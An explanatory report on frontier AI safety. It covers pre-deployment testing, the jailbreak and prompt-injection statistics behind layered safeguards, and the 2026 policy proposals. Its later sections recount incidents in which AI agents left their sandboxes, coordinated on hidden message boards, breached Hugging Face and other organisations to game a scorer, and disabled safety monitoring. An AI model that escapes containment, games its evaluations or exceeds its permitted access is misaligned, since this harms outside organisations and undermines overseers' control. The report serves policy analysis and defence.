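# Security and reliability gaps in frontier AI systems, and the case for demonstrating safety before deployment

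## What does it mean to demonstrate safety before deployment?

Demonstrating safety before deployment means producing evidence that an AI system is acceptably safe for a particular use before anyone puts it to that use. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer. Deployment can be internal, when a developer's own staff use the model, or external, when anyone else does. In both cases, the developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to deploy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, found no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

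### How developers make a model, and what turns it into an agent

A frontier model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Programmers set up a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, and an algorithm adjusts those strengths (the weights) whenever the network's output is wrong.

The first stage is pretraining. Over weeks or months, a network running on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound and learns the patterns that connect them. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't fitted to any particular job. The next stage is post-training, an important part of which is reinforcement learning: the model produces an output, the developer's system scores it, and an algorithm adjusts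 the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Much of a model's alignment, the degree to which it behaves as its developers and users intend, depends on post-training. But the score only approximates what the developer wants, and Bengio and colleagues warn that training too hard for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic.

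A model by itself returns text or images. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. The surrounding software runs the model in a loop, in which the model writes out a plan, calls a tool, receives the result and plans again. An agent's wrong action may do damage before anyone reads the log, whereas a chatbot's false statement has no effect until a person acts on it. This is why researchers are interested in monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions.

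Models built this way are hard to prove safe. Nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what it will do, the way engineers can work out from drawings what load a bridge will bear. Bengio and colleagues judge that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood. The evidence for safety therefore has to come mostly from running the model and observing its behaviour.

### The stages at which a model can do harm

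A model can do harm at five stages, the first of which comes before deployment, but public debate tends to treat release as a single moment.

1. Training and testing. An agent in a training run or a test already takes actions on real computers, so a flaw in the isolation around it can expose outside systems.
2. Internal deployment. Staff put the model to work on the developer's own code and research. Outsiders know little about this stage, although, as Bengio and colleagues point out, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.
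3. Release to selected partners. A limited group gets access first. If misuse or an unexpected fault turns up, the developer still has room to add safeguards before the number of users grows.
4. Public release. Anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface, including people who mean harm. The weights stay under the developer's control, so it can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.
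5. Publication of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it out of the developer's sight and strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it.

The further a model moves down this list, the less a developer can undo. Evidence that is good enough for a trial with twenty partner firms may be far too weak to justify publishing the weights, so calling a model "safe to deploy" means little without specifying the stage.

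### Security gaps and reliability gaps

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse or misbehaviour, such as refusal training, filters, isolation or monitoring. Security is resistance to deliberate attempts to misuse, manipulate or steal a system, and to the system's own attempts to exceed its limits. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or other material so that someone else's agent reads them and follows them against its user's wishes.

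In one example of a security gap, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user asked, and only that, in ordinary use, so a reliability gap can exist without an attacker. Tom's Hardware reports that on one of OpenAI's own safety benchmarks for computer use, 18.8% of outcomes with the model GPT-5.6 Sol were misaligned. With GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, the share fell to 3.4%, still about one outcome in thirty. The rate in everyday work may differ, since a benchmark may collect unusually awkward tasks. Bengio and colleagues, writing some months before Astra, concluded that techniques of the time could reduce failure rates,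 but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

The July incident does not fit neatly into either category. No outsider attacked OpenAI's models. The models did more than their task allowed, which seems like a reliability failure, but in doing so they got past a barrier, which makes it a security matter too. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of gap require different evidence. An average failure rate is a good measure of reliability, since a rate of 1% means roughly one mishap in a hundred tasks. It is a much weaker measure of security, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only about a hundred attempts to get past a filter that misses 1% of attacks, and may then have a phrasing that works every time.

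### Evaluating a model and assuring that it is safe

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation, in which people or models try to make a system or its safeguards fail. Developers report the results in a system card, a document they publish with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Assurance goes further, because it is a claim that the system is safe in general use, including in situations that nobody tested.

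Test results support a claim of safety only if the tests drew out the model's full ability, the test conditions resemble actual use, and the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts the last premise in doubt, and the other two are also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. They add that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they lack access or resources, so a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

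Anthropic raised a related complaint in a research paper of 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company argued that tests which give a model a single prompt and count refusals may not reveal how it behaves in real situations. A model may pass such a test by answering the first prompt properly, then give harmful information once the user has gradually shifted the context.

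Two proposals aim to narrow the gap between testing and assurance. The first is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The extra premises needed to get from test results to assurance have to be written down, so critics can challenge them. The second is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Business Standard notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, and an embedded evaluator would have less stake in the results.

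### Two defaults

Tests can also be inconclusive, neither uncovering a danger nor ruling one out, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the model. One default allows the developer to release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while the other requires the developer to hold it until they have shown that it is safe. Both lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, so the dispute is only about cases where it is unclear.

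A draft bill that Anthropic put to US lawmakers in October 2026 illustrates the first default. The government could block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an independent evaluator who saw such a threat would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to bring its evidence before a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. The department would bear the burden of proof, so the release would go ahead if its evidence fell short. The bill would also require developers to test their models and publish the results, but this is weaker than a duty to demonstrate safety because developers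 would not have to convince anyone with their evidence.

The closest existing practice to the second default is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets capability thresholds and states what it will do when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. This wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

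Such a policy mixes the two defaults. A developer may release a model that falls below the threshold, but once a model reaches it, the developer must first satisfy itself that the safeguards are adequate. Tests may not establish whether a model has reached the threshold. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution. In effect, they applied the second default when choosing safeguards, but not when deciding whether to release.

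### From voluntary testing to calls for proof, 2023–2026

The early history consists of promises. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) summarizes the underlying principle, which is that a company must make sure a product is safe before putting it into wide use. This is the second default almost word for word. But the companies committed only to internal and external security testing before release, with no pass mark in the wording given by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day, which excluded everything already on sale. The first company safety framework followed that September.

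The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 produced stronger language. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to have processes under which they would continue with a model that exceeded a threshold only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The phrase "if they assess" weakens this promise, because the company making it also judges whether it has met the terms. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, of which nine set conditions for stopping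 deployment and eight for stopping development.

In 2025, legal duties began to supplement the promises. The EU published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act, and California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical incidents. Legislators faced what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own practices but gives public bodies powers to verify their claims.

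In 2026, demands shifted towards developers providing evidence before they proceed. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July a US-led standards body modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that included evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A Senate draft reported days later would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An evaluation gate could follow either default, allowing or blocking deployment when results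 are inconclusive.

These calls come partly from companies with a commercial interest in the rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety views are sincere, but that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Some employees seem to have doubts too. According to an Axios report relayed in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, employees at both companies have raised concerns that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. The sources are unnamed, and outsiders cannot check them. When the lawyer Tam surveyed the congressional proposals in *United States*, none had become law, and US federal policy still rested largely on voluntary safeguards.

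## How well do safeguards against misuse and manipulation hold?

Skilled attackers now need hours to get past the best safeguards on frontier models, up from minutes. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, records universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards the institute had tested.

How much this matters depends on what a model can do without its safeguards. In December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, on the network of a fictional research company. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated company had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with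 attacks.

### The layers between a harmful request and a harmful answer

In a well-defended system, a harmful request has to get past several layers. An input classifier, often a smaller model, scores how likely the request is to concern a forbidden subject. If the score is low enough, the request goes on to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. If the main model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the answer and can block it before the user sees it.

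Refusal training uses examples to teach a model a general tendency to decline harmful requests, but this tendency may fail on requests unlike those in its training. A classifier has a narrower task, and the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Setting its cut-off is difficult because a stricter one stops more attacks but also blocks more students, doctors and security staff. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may therefore be easier to defend.

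Attackers and defenders often rely on the same cybersecurity knowledge, as OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post quoted in Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). Someone who asks how to exploit a flaw may intend to fix it. The text of the request can't establish their intent, so developers also consider who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot scheme for people doing defensive work. Two months later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it was extending the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 with looser limits on cyber requests.

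The last layer works after the model has answered. Staff and software search the records for patterns that no single message reveals, and the developer closes the accounts responsible. This can't take back an answer someone has already read, but it can limit how many more attempts that person gets. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists stronger protection against repeated misuse among the model's safeguards, though this is the company's own description. OpenAI also conceded in its 2025 post that the industry "cannot rely on any single category of safeguards".

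### Why prompt injection is a separate problem

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, prompt injection is an attack on the user, made through commands placed in text that the model reads. When someone asks an agent to summarise a page, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence, and the model predicts what should come next. A conventional program can keep commands and data in separate fields, so that it never executes the data. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both in the same sequence. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but this learned behaviour is weaker protection than a rule that the software enforces.

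Most safeguards against misuse do little to stop manipulation through planted instructions. An account check doesn't help because the user is a legitimate customer. A classifier that screens for dangerous subjects may also miss the attack, because an instruction to send someone a file is harmful only if the user didn't want it sent. The safeguard has to assess both the source of an instruction and its content.

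Defences reduce the success rate of prompt injection attacks but do not stop them all. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment that added defences one at a time. Without any, 73.2% of attacks succeeded on average across the models tested. A content filter lowered the figure to 41.0%, adding firmer boundaries between instructions and data lowered it to 23.4%, and the complete set of defences lowered it to 8.7%.

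Developers' figures for commercial models count an attack as successful if any of ten attempts works, so they can't be compared directly with that 8.7%. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, collected the results developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate had fallen slightly over time, but an attacker allowed ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

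Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do afterwards. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes that ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions hidden in text, should enforce a fixed policy on the agent's actions. The system would also track which data came from untrusted sources and ask a person to approve certain steps. However, an agent that keeps stopping for approval saves its user less work.

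### What testers have found when they attack the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's tests are the longest-running outside evidence on jailbreaks. The institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which work consistently enough to support a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. Davies (2025) distinguishes these from getting a model to say one toxic thing in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute. When the institute used the universal jailbreaks it found, models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

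Safeguards have become much harder to break, at least for some systems. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and biology is among the most heavily defended subjects. Davies puts the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

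An outsider might need longer than these experts did, because OpenAI gave the institute help that a real attacker doesn't have: unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, access to the written reasoning of its safety monitors, and the option of having some protections switched off so that testers could examine the rest. The institute measured whether the models complied, and it cautions that compliance doesn't establish that the information was accurate or that a novice could have used it.

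Even the best-defended systems could still be broken in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced that automated attacks could also produce universal jailbreaks against them. The institute later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

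*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how much money an attack costs. The researchers ran the same candidate jailbreaks against four leading models. Software had assembled 1,000 of them at random from a pool of mostly public techniques, and experts had put together another 500 from the same pool. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

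| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The dollar figures apply to someone using FAR.AI's own software. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, and such a jailbreak may not exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, adds that breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards alone cost $24.

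FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the institute had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. The two results are compatible because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The test can therefore identify poorly defended models, but a patient expert may still break the safeguards of one that passes.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models on behalf of Cisco, which sells security products, and found that the models ranked differently when an attacker could send more than one message. This supports Anthropic's complaint about tests that count refusals of single prompts.

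The evidence suggests that safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a developer puts into building and testing its defences. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many jailbreaks or more in the other four subjects.

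OpenAI says it has made this effort with its newest models. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", including over longer tasks. It bases this claim on its own offline tests and on jailbreak testing that included outsiders. If the claim is right, Astra improves on a model that had already withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but this is a developer's account of its own product.

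### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks is still likely to fail at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

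| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the success rate per attempt falls tenfold, an attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. Developers reported that attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts on their models up to mid-2025. If attempts are independent, each one would succeed about 7% of the time.

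Real attempts may not be independent, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports a small test of this. The experiment measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, obeyed an instruction planted in a text it had to summarise. The attempts were close to independent. With a warning in the prompt, the most effective kind of attack succeeded 45.4% of the time on one attempt, 82.7% over three and 99.5% over ten. Without the warning, the ten-attempt figure was 99.8%, so the warning made almost no difference to a persistent attacker. Resending the same prompt was somewhat less effective, with a 93.6% success rate after ten attempts. The samples were small and a frontier model may behave differently, but a weak defence would still lose its value against repeated attempts.

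Attackers also differ in skill. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents data from a prompt injection contest in which teams could adapt their attacks as they went. Teams that eventually got past a text classifier made 89 submissions on average before their first success, which would correspond to a success rate of about 1% per attempt. But the standard deviation was 426, and it would have been close to 89 if every attempt had the same odds. Some teams evidently got through much faster than others, so the average is a poor guide to how long a safeguard will hold against the best teams.

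Defenders can lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If a developer reliably closes an account after ten failed attacks, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Monitoring for repeated misuse is therefore worthwhile, but it helps less against prompt injection, where the attacker needs no account and thousands of agents may read the same page. At a success rate of 1%, a page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 100 of them.

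### When a second filter helps

Adding layers is the standard answer to imperfect safeguards. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying the two rates gives the share that gets past both, 1%, only if their misses are independent.

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If the second catches those 100 as reliably as any others, it stops 90 and lets 10 through, which is the hoped-for 1%. But if the developer trained both filters on similar examples, both may do poorly on the same unusual requests. The second filter might then miss 60 of the 100, plus 40 of the 900 that the first had already caught. It still misses 10% of all attacks, but 6% now get past both filters. If the two filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% get through.

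Shared blind spots seem to be common. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, defenses cut the success rate of prompt injection from 73.2% to 8.7%, and the attacks that still worked were mostly the most sophisticated ones. An attacker who used only sophisticated attacks would presumably have succeeded more than 8.7% of the time. To claim that the failure rates of layers multiply, a developer would have to measure how often an attack that gets past one layer also gets past the next, using attacks designed to beat both. Different kinds of layer probably share fewer blind spots than two similar filters do. An account check, for example, doesn't depend on the wording of a request.

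### The argument from cost

Developers reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be worth having, as long as it makes misuse so slow and expensive that many attackers give up and defenders gain time. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), the company said the best approach was to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, while keeping safeguards and oversight in place.

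There is good evidence that safeguards can be made harder to break. The institute's comparison shows a fortyfold increase in the expert effort required, and FAR.AI found a more than hundredfold difference between models on sale at the same time. In the prompt injection contest, successful teams needed an average of 506 submissions to get past a language model acting as a judge, nearly six times as many as for the text classifier. Timm and colleagues argue that the weaker developers could close much of the gap with methods their competitors already use and have described publicly.

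Whether the effort required is enough to deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. Seven hours is less than a working day for an expert, who may have to spend it only once, since others can reuse a universal jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop such an attack. The argument that safeguards deter misuse by demanding more effort is therefore fairly convincing for lone amateurs, but much less so for a criminal group or a state, which can hire experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, which can happen even if attacks take longer than they used to.

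Attackers can also choose which model to target. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker may turn to Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI estimates the cost at $58. The price of misuse therefore depends on which sufficiently capable model is cheapest to misuse. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards protects its own model but can't raise that price alone.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cyber safeguards, Kumari reports in *Explained*. A common scale would make it easier to tell how serious a newly discovered jailbreak is, but developers would still have to disclose what they find.

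### Models whose safeguards anyone can remove

The argument that safeguards make misuse harder largely fails for open-weight models. A downloaded copy runs without the developer's classifiers or account checks. It keeps its refusal training, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove this cheaply. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

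The problem also affects closed models that customers can fine-tune, or train further on their own examples, but it is milder because the developer can inspect the examples and withdraw the service. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, includes the protection of safeguards from fine-tuning among its 37 indicators.

For open-weight models, the more promising idea is to filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous knowledge. The institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unsure how precise or effective the method can be in practice. Cybersecurity looks like a hard case, because a model that knows nothing about exploiting software would also be little help in defending it.

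Open-weight models have become more capable, but their security has not improved as much. In an index that the security vendor F5 discussed in August 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 models on capability and 24th on security. F5 also cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

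That lag limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The institute describes their benefit as an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare. Epoch's estimate is for general capability, and the lag in cyber skills may be longer or shorter. If the cyber lag is also about four months, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would give defenders only until about April to prepare for a capability that appeared in December.

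## Can developers contain and protect their own models?

Developers have not reliably contained their most capable models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests. It is harder to judge whether developers can protect a model's weights from theft, because they publish little about their defences and outsiders have verified even less.

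Containment means stopping a running model from leaving the environment its developer set up. Weight security means stopping people from copying the files that hold the model. A developer can succeed at one and fail at the other, although both depend on controlling what leaves its network.

### What is supposed to hold a model during a test

Agents under test run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and separate network controls determine what the sandbox can reach. But agents often need things from outside, such as software packages. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so agents fetched packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. Any flaw in that service therefore weakened the isolation.

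Isolation matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers switch off some safeguards for them. They do this because a test can't measure how well a model could attack a target if the model refuses to try. ExploitGym, the test that led to the July incident, gives an agent software with a specified weakness. The agent has to exploit the weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that the company uses in its products.

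### The Hugging Face incident

The trouble began in training runs in May. Some tasks unintentionally depended on files that the agents couldn't reach. While looking for those files, agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May some had also used the service to reach the internet. Over May and June OpenAI was training several research models, including the one that later carried out most of the attack. The company trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it.

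OpenAI's staff or security tools picked up signs of this behaviour three times before the breach, and once after it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
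| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and connected its agents to the breach the next day |

The rebuild erased the message board, but on 8 July agents set up another and regained access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

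On 10 July an agent found 14 working, publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers and running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

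The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July, which did not concern Hugging Face, led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

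OpenAI noticed nothing until eight days after the intrusion began, and it then detected a different intrusion. Isolation failed because the package service had flaws that nobody knew about. The configuration was also weak, since many agents shared one login to the service and some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in these tests, as the company has acknowledged, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. Information about the message board also did not reach the people who needed it.

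The isolation failure is the easiest to excuse, because no developer can rule out unknown flaws in the software it uses. The decision to continue is harder to excuse, because OpenAI restarted cyber tests two days after responders found an administrator-level compromise on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

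### What drove the agents to attack

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as cheating, with the agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents didn't need to steal the answers, because within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the following days looking for a way to make the cheating look legitimate.

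OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, acknowledges this, so the two explanations are more similar than they first appear.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the board. Hiding the answer keys would therefore have done little to prevent the attack. Removing broken tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have done more, though neither would stop an agent that had another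 reason to leave its sandbox.

METR's account is the best outside evidence available about how the agents behaved during the incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation excluded the earlier training incidents, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the planned repairs, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed its containment.

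### Other escapes and breaches in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The breaches happened because Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. Detection was also slow, since some of the cases were about three months old when the public learned of them. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

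Meta has also revealed that a model reached real organisations during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The model's isolation must therefore have failed in some way. OpenAI has since reported that its agents hacked into or interfered with US government websites, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

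These disclosures make it unlikely that the July breach was due to something peculiar to OpenAI's systems. They can't be used to rank the companies, however, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may then look less safe.

On 20 September, another configuration error let a model that OpenAI was training get past its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had already tightened its isolation after the July incident. This did not prevent a similar failure, but this time the company noticed within minutes.

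### How much the repairs have improved

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and another barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these barriers. It no longer relies on sandboxing alone, so it has expanded its monitoring.

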